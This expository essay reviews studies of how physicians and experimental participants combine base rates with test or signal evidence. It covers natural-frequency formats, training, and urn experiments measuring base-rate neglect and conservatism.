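In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked a group of physicians about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. The physicians had to estimate how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, knowing nothing else about the person. The question did not give the test's sensitivity, but if the test catches every case, its likelihood ratio is 100/5 = 20, which turns prior odds of 1:999 into 20:999, a probability of about 2%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the physicians gave this answer and 45% answered 95%. A physician could arrive at 95% either by reading the false-positive rate as the share of positive results that are false or by ignoring the prevalence, so the answer doesn't show which mistake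 the physician made.

Later groups did little better. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* describes a 2014 repeat in which 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students gave the right answer. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave 553 American primary-care practitioners a version that stated a sensitivity of 100%, in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. The median answer was still 95%, so the physicians in 1978 probably weren't misled by the lack of a stated sensitivity. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance of disease after a negative result was 5%, but the correct answer is zero because the test never misses a case.

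In 1982, David Eddy reported how physicians answered the earlier medical test problem, with its prevalence of 1%, when it was posed as a question about mammograms. According to Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, 95 out of 100 put the chance of cancer after a positive result between 70% and 80%, about ten times the correct 7.8%. Eddy attributed these answers to the inverse fallacy, but the physicians could also have subtracted the false positive rate from the true positive rate. The answers are too low to come from ignoring the base rate completely.

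In a 1998 study by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer, 24 experienced physicians, including some heads of departments, estimated the probability that a patient with a positive screening test had colon cancer. They all read that the prevalence was 0.3%, the sensitivity 50% and the false-positive rate 3%, which gives a posterior of about 5%. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and only one was close to 5%. No single error can produce such a range, and a patient's idea of her risk would have depended mostly on which physician she saw.

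Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 22 studies in which health professionals or students had to combine a prior with a test's accuracy. The share of correct answers ranged from 0% to 61% in the 13 studies that reported it. Most participants overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result. Researchers have studied negative results much less. In the one study that asked only about a negative result, 56% of participants gave a higher probability of disease than the one they started with. Complete base-rate neglect can produce this error. A negative result in Eddy's problem has a likelihood ratio of 0.22, and someone who took that as the posterior odds would answer 18%, far above the prior of 1%.

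### Experience and reflection

It is unclear whether clinical experience helps. Two of the studies that Whiting and colleagues reviewed found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors. In another, 29% of newly qualified doctors estimated the probability accurately, compared with 15% of more experienced ones.

Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, tested 30 physicians from two German hospitals and 56 undergraduates in psychology and medicine. Each participant answered eight problems about tests for conditions such as prostate cancer, malaria and HIV, with all the numbers given in percentages. They typed their answers to four problems, chose from four options in the other four, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. The confidence rating was added to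 the score for a correct answer and subtracted for a wrong one, so the average score could range from −4 to 4.

Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants got it wrong. The physicians' average score was −0.55 and the students' was −0.83. This difference of 0.22 standard deviations could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.66). The students were a demanding comparison group because psychology students study a lot of statistics.

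Among the physicians, the 19 specialists and senior physicians averaged −0.15 and the 11 residents −1.24. The difference is large (0.79 standard deviations), but the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.55. The specialists made fewer errors on seven of the eight problems, so lower confidence in wrong answers does not fully explain their better scores. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Its correlation with the score was 0.21, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation.

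Both positive findings are fragile. Hefter and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, both results would be right at the usual 5% significance threshold. Even if the gap between specialists and residents is real, it may not come from experience. Hefter and colleagues note that people with stronger analytical skills may be more likely to reach senior posts.

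### The same test in counts of women

In 1995 Gigerenzer and Hoffrage rewrote problems like Eddy's without percentages. Out of 1,000 women screened, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of these 10 get a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also get one. How many of the women with a positive mammogram have cancer?

| Step | In percentages | In counts |
|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer | 100% − 1% = 99% | 990, stated |
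| True positives | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | 8, stated |
| False positives | 99% × 9.6% = 9.5% | 95, stated |
| All positives | 0.8% + 9.5% = 10.3% | 8 + 95 = 103 |
| Positives who have cancer | 0.8 / 10.3 = 7.8% | 8 out of 103 |

With counts, the reader can skip the subtraction and both multiplications, because whoever wrote the problem has already done them. The reader can also skip the division if "8 out of 103" is an acceptable answer. The reader doesn't need the base rate either, since the 8 and the 95 already reflect how many women have cancer and how many do not.

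Counts that keep the base rate in this way are called *natural frequencies*. Other counts lose it. For example, 80 out of 100 women with cancer test positive, as do 96 out of 1,000 women without it, but these two groups no longer have the sizes they have in the population. Someone who adds up the positives would wrongly conclude that 80 out of 176 women who test positive, or 45%, have cancer. To get the right answer, she would still have to bring in the base rate and do the multiplications.

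The students in the 1995 study solved nearly half of the problems presented in natural frequencies. Their success rate with percentages was 16% according to Johnson and Tubau and 22% according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a 2023 review. Professionals also do better with counts. When Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave the colon cancer problem in counts to another 24 physicians, 16 found the right answer. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports that managers got 20% of answers right with percentages and 39% with counts. On harder problems, with two or three tests, three possible results or three possible diseases, Hoffrage and colleagues found that counts raised medical students' success rate by an average of 37 percentage points.

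Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the Casscells problem in counts, and 72% of people solved it, compared with 18% in the original study. This difference exaggerates the effect of counts, because Cosmides and Tooby tested different people and their longer text also stated that the test catches every case and explained what a false positive is.

Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled the results of 35 articles in 2017. Without a diagram, an average of 4% of participants solved the problems in percentages and 24% solved them in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. The odds of a correct answer are almost eight times as high with counts, a very large effect for a change of wording. But about three-quarters of participants still fail with counts. This does not support what Hoffrage and colleagues wrote about the old claim that people are poor Bayesians, which was that it "holds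 only when information is presented in probabilities".

### Why most people still fail with counts

Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, studied how people work out their answers. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg one problem in percentages and one in counts. One was about heroin addiction and needle marks, and the other about drunk drivers and accidents. The students had a calculator and no time limit, and had to write down their calculations. The question about the counts asked for a "proportion", so that either "5%" or "10 out of 200" was a natural reply.

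Of the students who received counts, 49% turned them back into percentages and calculated with those. Only 18% of the students who received percentages turned them into counts. Success depended mostly on the format in which the students calculated:

| Format of the problem | Format of the calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Percentages | Counts | 53% |
| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
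| Counts | Percentages | 9% |

Weber and colleagues suggest that schooling is the cause. German pupils spend years calculating with probabilities, and many may think counts aren't proper mathematics. Psychologists have long known that people stick to a method they have practised even when an easier one is available, and call this the Einstellung effect.

The students chose their own method, but the better ones don't seem to have chosen counts more often. The 42 students training to teach mathematics at academic secondary schools got 50% of the problems right, compared with 21% for the rest, yet they were no more likely to calculate with counts. People who choose counts may still differ in other ways from people who don't.

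Even if switching to percentages fully explained why the students who switched did worse, it would account for less than half of the failures. Of the answers to problems in counts, 64% were wrong. If the students who switched had kept the counts and done as well as those who did keep them, 39% would still have been wrong. The share who switch may also be lower in most other studies, where the question is worded as "how many out of how many", which makes counts the obvious form for an answer.

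### Adapted minds or visible sets

Researchers agree that natural frequencies help but disagree about why. One explanation is evolutionary. For most of human history, people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, and a running tally of cases has the form of natural frequencies, whereas percentages are a recent invention. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that the mind has a specialised, automatic mechanism for reasoning about the frequencies of events, which it can't use for the probability of a single event. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made a weaker claim, that the mind's methods are suited to information gathered case by case, and put more emphasis on how natural frequencies simplify the arithmetic.

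The rival explanation, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman, is the *nested-sets account*. Women who have cancer and test positive are a subset of all women who test positive, and the answer is the subset's share of the larger set. Counts make this easy to see, while "80%" and "9.6%" obscure it because they are shares of two separate groups. On this view, people need no special mechanism for frequencies, and anything that shows how the sets fit together should help.

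Researchers tested the two explanations by varying the form of the numbers separately from the way the sets fit together. If people are simply better with counts, counts that do not keep the base rate should also help. Johnson and Tubau report that such counts are not much better than percentages, and that both sides now accept this. Whole numbers can also describe a single person, who might have 10 chances in 100 of being infected. Studies after 1995 led many researchers to conclude that it matters little whether a problem is about many people or one, as long as the sets are clear. These findings are strong evidence against a mechanism that works only for frequencies, but weaker evidence against Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's account, because their definition of natural frequencies always included the way the sets fit together.

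Differences between people are also some evidence against an automatic mechanism, which should work about equally well in everyone. In the Regensburg study, the academically stronger students did far better than the others, and Hefter and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which more reflective people solved more Bayesian problems. Children's results depend strongly on age. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) describes a Beijing study in which a sixth of fourth-graders, a third of fifth-graders and most sixth-graders could solve problems in counts, but no child could solve them in percentages. The failure with percentages fits both explanations, since these children would have had to multiply percentages.

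Diagrams can show the sets while leaving the numbers as percentages, so they offer another test. Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, gave 111 medical students four problems each: one as text with percentages, one as text with counts, one as a tree diagram with percentages and one as a tree diagram with counts. The tree diagrams split the population by disease and then by test result.

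| Format | Correct | Median time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, text | 6% | 9 min 59 s |
| Percentages, tree | 22% | 5 min 47 s |
| Counts, text | 42% | 4 min 13 s |
| Counts, tree | 60% | 2 min 55 s |

The tree helped in both formats, as the nested-sets account predicts. But counts in a text worked much better than percentages in a tree, so seeing the structure is not enough. This is probably because a tree with percentages still leaves all the multiplication to the reader. (The ten-minute figure for percentages in a text is based on only about seven correct answers.) Other kinds of diagram have had mixed success, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*.

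Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, asked 335 students for joint probabilities instead of the posterior, such as the probability that a woman has cancer and tests positive. Counts had no general advantage over percentages on this task. Students did better with counts in a double tree, a diagram that splits the population by disease from above and by test result from below, but better with percentages in an ordinary two-by-two table.

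Both results follow from how much work the reader has to do with each display. A table in percentages contains the joint probability, so the reader only has to find it. With a table of counts, the reader has to find two numbers and combine them, as in "160 out of 10,000". A double tree in percentages doesn't contain the joint probability, so the reader has to multiply, while a double tree in counts again requires only finding two numbers. The scoring may also have favoured percentages somewhat, since an answer in counts was marked correct only if both numbers were.

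If people had a general gift for counts, it should have shown up with the table too. The evidence better fits the view that people succeed when they can see which numbers to use and have little left to calculate. Natural frequencies meet both conditions in the standard problem, so that problem alone can't distinguish between the explanations. The evolutionary account might still be true of how people learn from experience, but it isn't needed to explain these questionnaire results. Johnson and Tubau suggest setting it aside for now and studying which steps people get wrong.

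### Teaching the translation

Test results usually come as percentages, so it matters in practice whether people can learn to turn these into counts. The best-known evidence comes from 160 gynaecologists who attended a training course. The share who could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer rose from 21% before the course to 87% after it. Hoffrage and colleagues present these figures as the success rates with percentages and with natural frequencies, but Gigerenzer, who ran the study with others, says that the 87% came after the gynaecologists had been taught to translate percentages into natural frequencies. The rise is therefore evidence for the training, not for the format alone. The study also compared the same doctors before and after the course, with no untrained group.

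*Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 577 medical students in Berlin immediately before and after a one-hour class. The students learned to draw a tree, fill it with counts and read off the answer, and they practised on real medical tests. The share who solved a problem stated in percentages rose from 36% to 64%, and the share who solved one stated in counts rose from 68% to 89%. On the problem in percentages, 173 students improved and 8 got worse.

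The test problems were about poisonous mushrooms and members of a choir, so the students had to apply the method outside medicine. But they saw the same two problems both times, an hour apart, and some of the gain may come from practice. Because the mushroom problem always used percentages and the choir problem always used counts, the gap between 36% and 68% combines the effect of the format with any difference in difficulty between the problems.

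People can also apply the method to harder problems than the ones they were taught. Hoffrage and colleagues taught people to use counts with a single test that is either positive or negative. The participants then solved 81% of problems with two tests and 40% of problems with a test that has three possible results. In an earlier study that Gigerenzer describes, people who had learned the method in under two hours showed no sign of forgetting it three months later.

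Voluntary training may miss the doctors who need it most. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, a randomised trial by Ben-Shlomo, Collin and colleagues (2015), doctors who already knew more were more likely to open an optional tutorial. Among patients, those who most need help seem to gain most from a good display. The editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes a study in which grids showing natural frequencies helped patients more if they were poor with numbers.

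### Estimates for realistic patients

All these problems state the base rate, but a doctor usually has to estimate it herself, and a wrong estimate can be very misleading. For a rapid coronavirus test that Hefter and colleagues describe, a positive result means a 2% chance of infection when 5 in 10,000 people are infected and an 82% chance when 1,000 in 10,000 are.

Morgan and colleagues studied this harder task with the same 553 practitioners, about half of whom were still in residency. The practitioners read about four patients and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one, without being told the prevalence or the accuracy of the test. The first patient was a feverish smoker with a cough who might have pneumonia. The second was a 45-year-old woman at a routine visit with no particular risk of breast cancer. The third was a 43-year-old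 woman with unusual chest pain who might have cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart. The fourth was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no other symptom of infection. The table gives the median estimates and, in brackets, the range that a panel of experts drew from published research.

| Disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
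| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Every median estimate is too high, including those from before the test. The practitioners therefore started from wrong priors, which is a different problem from base-rate neglect. For breast cancer, the wrong prior explains most of the error. In the research, a positive mammogram has a likelihood ratio between 13 and 33, so Bayes' rule would raise a prior of 5% to between 41% and 63%. The median answer of 50% falls within that range.

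Medians can hide what individuals do, so Morgan and colleagues also divided each practitioner's odds after the test by their odds before it, to get the likelihood ratio each had in effect used. For a positive mammogram the median ratio was 44, which is somewhat too high. For a positive exercise stress test for ischaemia it was 21, but the research supports a ratio between 2 and 2.7. A ratio of 21 would raise a prior of 10% to 70%, when it should rise to only about 20%. For a negative mammogram the median ratio was 1, so the typical practitioner did not change their estimate, although the result should cut the odds to a quarter or less. For the urine culture, the median ratios matched the research for both positive and negative results. Practitioners therefore don't misjudge all tests in the same direction, and a training course in Bayes' rule would not correct their priors.

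*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) surveyed 414 family physicians in Istanbul and found the same inflated priors. Their median estimates before any test were 10% for breast cancer, where the evidence indicated 0.2%, and 5% for colorectal cancer, where it indicated 0.06%.

These case studies are closer to practice than the word problems, but they are still questionnaires. Many of the American practitioners worked in academic hospitals, whose patients are sicker than average, so their priors may suit the people they usually see. They may have taken "positive" to mean a strikingly abnormal scan. They also had to estimate probabilities, which they may never normally express as numbers. One practitioner remarked that doing so "isn't how you do medicine". Morgan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only about 10% of practitioners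 went on to reason with probabilities after recognising a familiar pattern of illness.

A doctor who misjudges a probability can still make the right decision, because the decision also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose that failing to treat an infection is nine times as bad as giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the probability of infection is above 10%. In the survey, 73% of practitioners said they would give antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative X-ray. Their median estimate of 50% was far too high, but the probability based on the evidence is between 10% and 19%, so they would be right to treat anyway. For the man with foul-smelling urine, 71% said they would give antibiotics after a positive culture. His probability of infection based on the evidence is at most 8.3%, so by the same standard they would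 be wrong to treat him.

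## Paid experiments with urns and coloured balls

A doctor may overestimate the chance of a disease because she misjudges how common it is, misjudges how good the test is, or combines the two badly. Participants in urn experiments know both the prior and the reliability of the signal, so their errors come mostly from combining them. There are usually two urns (or bags or decks of cards) with different proportions of two colours. The experimenter selects one at random, with a probability the participants know, and draws one or more balls from it. Participants see the balls but not which urn they came from, and report the probability that it was, say, the mostly red one.

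*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) repeats an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards, who began this research with his students in the 1960s. One of two bags is chosen with equal probability. One has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other has the reverse. Twelve draws with replacement give 8 red chips and 4 blue. Because there are four more red chips than blue, the likelihood ratio is 7/3 to the fourth power, or about 30. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is therefore 97%, but most people say 70% or 80%.

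Economists usually pay participants for accuracy. Under a *quadratic scoring rule*, someone who reports a probability r loses (1 − r)² of the prize if the hypothesis is true and r² if it is false. If she really believes the probability is p, she expects to lose

p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r²

The expected penalty is smallest when the reported probability r equals the person's actual belief p, so someone who cares only about her average winnings does best by answering honestly. A cautious person can reduce her risk by answering closer to 50%, so many experimenters pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, which removes the reason to hedge.

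The incentive to be exactly right is still weak. With a prize of one euro, the expected loss in euros is the square of the error, so someone who answers 80% when 41% is correct loses about 15 cents on average. But larger sums don't seem to help much. *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating* (Agranov and Reshidi, 2024) cites an experiment by Uri Gneezy and colleagues in which high stakes hardly changed base-rate neglect.

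The urn design avoids several objections to the cab problem. Birnbaum's witness might be more careful about saying "Green" because most cabs are Blue, but the chance of drawing a given colour from an urn doesn't depend on how likely that urn was to be chosen. Participants also don't have to decide whether anyone deserves blame. If they watch the draw, they have less reason to suspect that the experimenter picked the evidence to make a point, as they might with the description of Jack. This advantage is weaker in online experiments, where a computer makes the draw and participants have to trust that it was done as described. The experimenter can also change one number at a time and give the same person many problems.

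### Separate weights for the prior and the signal

The economist David Grether introduced the standard way of describing the answers in 1980. It gives Bayes' rule two exponents:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

Bayes' rule has α = 1 and β = 1. The exponent α is the weight on the prior, written as b in the earlier comparison of errors, so α = 0 means perfect base-rate neglect. A person with β below 1 treats the signal as weaker than it is (*underinference*), and a person with β above 1 treats it as stronger (*overinference*). The exponents describe only people's answers, so someone whose answers fit α = ½ may not have calculated a square root.

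With the cab problem's numbers, the prior odds are 15:85, and the likelihood ratio is 4 for a positive signal and ¼ for a negative one.

| α (prior) | β (signal) | Answer after a positive signal | Answer after a negative signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41% | 4% |
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| ½ | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 1 | ½ | 26% | 8% |
| ½ | ½ | 46% | 17% |

Someone who gives both the prior and the signal half their proper weight answers 46% after a positive signal. This is close to correct because the prior and the signal point in opposite directions, so the two errors nearly cancel. After a negative signal they point the same way, so the errors add up, and the same person answers 17% when the correct figure is 4%.

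A single answer therefore can't identify the error. An answer of 63% fits α = ½ and β = 1, but it fits equally well with α = 1 and β = 1.63, which would mean that the person used the prior correctly and overreacted to the signal. Answers to both signals can separate the two explanations if the person uses the same weights each time. The signal's contribution to the log-odds has the opposite sign in the two answers, so adding their log-odds cancels it and leaves a sum that depends only on α.

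An experiment with a 50:50 prior is a good way to measure β alone, because prior odds of 1:1 stay 1:1 whatever the value of α. Researchers can isolate α, the weight on the prior, by using an uninformative signal, since its likelihood ratio is 1 and stays 1 at any exponent.

### Conservatism

Edwards and his student Lawrence Phillips reported in 1966 that people who saw chips drawn from a bag revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. They called this *conservatism* and modelled it with a weight β below 1 on the evidence and full weight on the prior. The shortfall was larger when each chip was more informative. Part of it came from the answer scale, since people gave less extreme answers when they answered in probabilities than when they answered in odds.

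Conservatism is also worse with larger samples. Kahneman and Tversky showed this in 1972 with two decks of cards, one with two-thirds of its cards marked X and the other with one-third. The median estimate of the probability that the cards came from the first deck was 68% when 4 of 6 cards drawn were X, 70% for 8 of 12, and 70% for 40 of 60. The correct answers are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. Participants apparently went by the proportion of X cards, which was the same each time, but the correct answer depends on how many more X cards than other cards are drawn. Later studies found that sample size has some effect, but much less than it should.

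One old explanation is that people update properly but misjudge how likely different samples are. In 1968 Cameron Peterson, Wesley DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 undergraduates how probable various samples were from each urn. For samples of five or eight, the students spread the probability too evenly. When the researchers applied Bayes' rule to the students' own likelihoods, the results mostly matched the posteriors the students had given. But Benjamin points out that this explanation can't easily account for underinference from a single ball, because people presumably know that an urn with 70% red balls produces a red one 70% of the time.

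Grether seems to have known this literature, but his 1980 paper doesn't mention it. He told Benjamin that, as he recalled, a referee had asked him to take the references out. He presented the experiment as a test of whether people still rely on representativeness when they are paid and have experience. In one urn, two-thirds of the balls were marked with a particular letter, and in the other, half were. Participants knew the prior (one-third, one-half or two-thirds), saw six draws, and guessed which urn the balls came from. In some conditions they earned a bonus for guessing correctly.

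In some trials, the sample resembles one urn but Bayes' rule favours the other. Suppose the first urn has a prior of one-third and four of the six balls drawn have its letter. The sample matches that urn's proportions exactly, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.4, so the posterior is 41% and the other urn is the better guess. Grether found that people gave the prior too little weight compared with the sample, though they did not ignore it. They were also especially likely to choose an urn when the sample matched its proportions exactly. Grether's own later experiments gave equivocal results on this extra effect, and Benjamin found almost no sign of it in the pooled data, although the estimate was imprecise. Since participants chose an urn and never reported a probability, the 1980 data can't show the absolute size of α and β.

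Benjamin pooled 16 papers that used two equally informative kinds of ball and reported enough detail to calculate the right answer. The estimates below are for samples that participants saw all at once.

| Weight | All experiments | Experiments that paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Signal (β), samples of any size | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Signal (β), one ball | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Prior (α) | 0.60 | 0.43 |

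All the weights are below 1. Benjamin notes that people can underweight the signal (conservatism) and the prior (base-rate neglect) at once, and on average they do, so the two findings don't conflict. Psychologists sometimes discuss them as rivals because a conservative person changes their estimate too little, while someone who neglects the base rate often changes it too much.

The estimates from paid experiments give a reasonable prediction for the cab problem. With α = 0.43 and β = 0.86, the predicted answer is 61%, well above the correct 41%, because these values underweight the prior more than the signal. Agranov and Reshidi used the cab problem's numbers in a paid experiment and got an average answer of 64%. The agreement may be partly luck, because the estimate of β comes from just seven problems with a single ball and the estimate of α comes mostly from other problems.

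### Weak signals and strong signals

Benjamin concluded that underinference is "by far the dominant direction of bias". Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed a gap in the evidence for this. The appendix to Benjamin's survey lists more than 500 experimental treatments with symmetric signals, but none used a signal less than 60% accurate.

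In an online experiment in 2021, a computer picked a Green or a Purple deck with equal probability and drew one card, a Diamond or a Spade. The 500 participants saw the card and how many of each suit were in each deck, then estimated the probability that it came from each deck. Across questions, the card's accuracy ranged from 50.5% to about 95%, in 16 steps. Because the prior was 50:50, the correct probability for the deck the card favoured was equal to the card's accuracy. Five randomly chosen participants received a bonus of $100 or $10, and more accurate answers raised the chance of getting $100.

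Participants inferred too little from cards that were more than two-thirds accurate, as in earlier studies, but too much from cards that were less than 60% accurate. The crossover was at about 64%. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve in which a signal's perceived strength is 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is its true strength and strength is measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The curve implies the following answers and weights.

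| Accuracy of the card (correct answer) | Answer the curve predicts | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% | 2.2 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 64% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.8 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.7 |

People treat the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they are, but this shifts their answer by less than one percentage point. Underinference from the strongest signals shifts it by seven points. Overinference from weak signals would matter mainly to someone who receives many of them or has to pay for them. In another part of the experiment, participants could buy up to three cards. Most bought at least one when the cards were 52.5% accurate and not worth the 50-cent price, while 81% bought fewer than the optimal three when the cards were 73% accurate.

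A simple dislike of answering "50%" doesn't explain the overinference, because 69 of the 72 people who drew a card from decks with equal numbers of each suit answered exactly 50%. Although only the proportions in the deck should matter, the crossover point was 68% when the deck had 1,665 cards and 61% when it had 337, so it isn't a fixed feature of human judgment.

Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in more than 5 million transactions from a sports-betting market and in the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. They used the comparison described earlier, between how much beliefs move and how much uncertainty falls. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news probably contained little information. Close to the outcome, when news is more informative, they moved too little or about the right amount. This suggests that the pattern isn't confined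 to small stakes, but time to the outcome is only a proxy for signal strength, and option prices also reflect how much traders dislike risk.

### The same information as a prior or as a second signal

Agranov and Reshidi tested 1,202 Americans online, each in one of twelve versions of a task about whether a project was a success or a failure. Participants answered for 20 rounds, learning the outcome after each, and one in five had a chance of a $20 bonus that depended on accuracy. In the version closest to the cab problem, a project had an 85% chance of failing, and a signal that was right 80% of the time indicated success.

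Another group started with a 50:50 prior and received two signals at once. One was right 85% of the time and indicated failure, and the other was right 80% of the time and indicated success. The first signal alone lowers the chance of success to 15%, which is the prior the other group was given, so the correct answer is again 41%. This group's average answer was 42%, compared with 64% in the group that was told the 15% prior. The difference was present from the first round.

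This is one of the largest improvements produced without changing the numbers. It seems to depend more on timing than on the word "prior". When the two signals arrived one after the other, with the "success" signal last, the average rose back to 61%.

The 42% doesn't show that people can do the calculation, however. Two signals of nearly equal accuracy nearly cancel, so anyone who notices this and leans slightly towards the better one will get close to the right answer. Subtracting the five-point difference in accuracy from 50% gives 45%, and giving both signals half their weight gives 46%. These methods differ more from Bayes' rule for a harder pair of signals, with accuracies of 95% and 85%. The correct answer is then 23%, while subtraction gives 40% and half weights give 35%. People's average answer was 33%, still much closer than the 62% from people who received the same information as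 a prior and one signal.

Across six pairs of signals, errors grew with the gap between the two accuracies and with their overall level. Agranov and Reshidi attribute this to the shape of Bayes' rule, which people follow only partly. Accuracies of 85% and 80% differ by five points, as do 97% and 92%, but the odds are 5.7 and 4 for the first pair and 32 and 11.5 for the second. If the better signal says "failure" and the other says "success", the probability of success is 41% with the first pair and 26% with the second, a difference that a person who thinks in percentage points will mostly miss.

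The average answer of 64% when the prior was stated also describes few participants. Many averaged close to 80%, the answer that ignores the prior, while others were close to the Bayesian answer or stayed near 50%. An α of about ½ fits the group but would be a poor estimate for any one participant.

Most people gave exactly the right answer when they had a 50:50 prior and only one signal. When a signal that was right 95% of the time indicated failure, almost 80% of participants put the chance of success at exactly 5%. This seems to contradict the underinference from strong signals in the card experiment. One likely reason is that Agranov and Reshidi stated the signal's accuracy as a percentage, and with a 50:50 prior participants only had to copy that percentage or subtract it from 100. In the card experiment, they had to work out the accuracy from the numbers of cards. Someone committing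 the inverse fallacy would also copy the percentage, so these correct answers don't show that anyone understood why they were correct.

When the right answer is 5%, a careless answer can be 95 points too high but only 5 points too low, so mistakes pull the average towards the middle. In this experiment the median answers were exactly right, but the averages were a few points off. Some of the underinference in studies that report only averages may come from such mistakes.

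### Different people, different errors

Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, measured both errors in each person by asking for more than one number. Participants imagined a bag of red and blue chips and drew an eleven-bar histogram of how probable they thought it was that the bag was 0% red, 10% red, and so on up to 100%. In the main condition, 107 people drew one histogram before seeing any chips and another after seeing four red chips and one blue.

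A full histogram contains information that a single estimate leaves out. Two people may both expect a third of the chips to be red, but one thinks the bag is nearly all one colour, probably blue, while the other thinks it is a mixture with somewhat more blue. After seeing one red chip, the first should expect more than 70% of the chips to be red, and the second only 43%. The histogram's shape also helps to distinguish the errors. Someone who ignores her prior puts the peak in the wrong place or leaves out a second peak that should remain, while someone who underweights the chips draws a peak that is too low and wide.

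About half of the participants gave their own prior almost no weight, and 18% gave it nearly full weight. About half underweighted the chips. Neglecting the prior and underweighting the chips were essentially unrelated (a correlation of 0.04).

People gave more weight to a prior when it was supplied than when they drew it themselves. Of 121 participants who saw a histogram that favoured bags with 80% red chips, 39% practically ignored it and only 3% gave it nearly full weight. Both results may partly reflect reasonable doubts about the prior rather than error. In the first experiment, people had to draw a prior for a bag they knew nothing about, and some may not have believed what they drew. In the second, the prior supposedly came from a previous participant, and a sensible person might not fully trust that source. Howe and colleagues also paid everyone a flat 60 pence, so nobody earned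 more by being careful.

### Urns and stories

Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, compared a story with an abstract urn in an experiment with 379 participants in Siena, using the same probabilities in each version. In the story, one of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. In each of ten rounds, a clue named the real thief with probability 45%, the other suspect with probability 30%, and neither with probability 25%. In the urn version, balls of two colours replaced the suspects, and white balls replaced the clues that named nobody. In a third version, participants read the same story but, in place of the empty clues, received a message saying that there was no new information. A quadratic scoring rule determined participants' pay.

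A white ball or an empty clue is equally likely whichever hypothesis is true, so participants should not change their answers after seeing one. Most of them often changed their answers anyway.

| Version | How often people changed their answer after an uninformative signal | Average size of the change | Share of people whose answers best fit a rule of returning to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with empty clues | 76% | 14 points | 37% |
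| Urn with white balls | 64% | 10 points | 22% |
| Story with "no information" | 62% | 5 points | 9% |

Many of the changes in the first two versions were to exactly 50%, even when the earlier evidence clearly favoured one side. Grether's formula gives 50% for perfect base-rate neglect, because the likelihood ratio is 1 and with α = 0 the prior odds become 1 as well. Kahneman and Tversky's participants did the same with the uninformative description of Dick.

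The version with a story and plain "no information" messages produced the smallest errors, so the story itself was not the problem. Albertazzi and colleagues conclude that the irrelevant details interfere with updating. People may also have doubted that a clue in a crime story was worthless, even though they knew the probabilities, but that explains the results with the white balls less well.

### Why the weights go wrong

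Augenblick and colleagues attribute their results to noisy perception of signal strength. They propose that people have only a vague sense of how strong a signal is, so they lean on their idea of how strong signals usually are. This makes weak signals seem stronger than they are and strong signals seem weaker. Consistent with this explanation, people who did better on a short test of reflective thinking made smaller errors in both directions. So did people whose answers were more consistent, although the researchers measured consistency and errors from the same answers.

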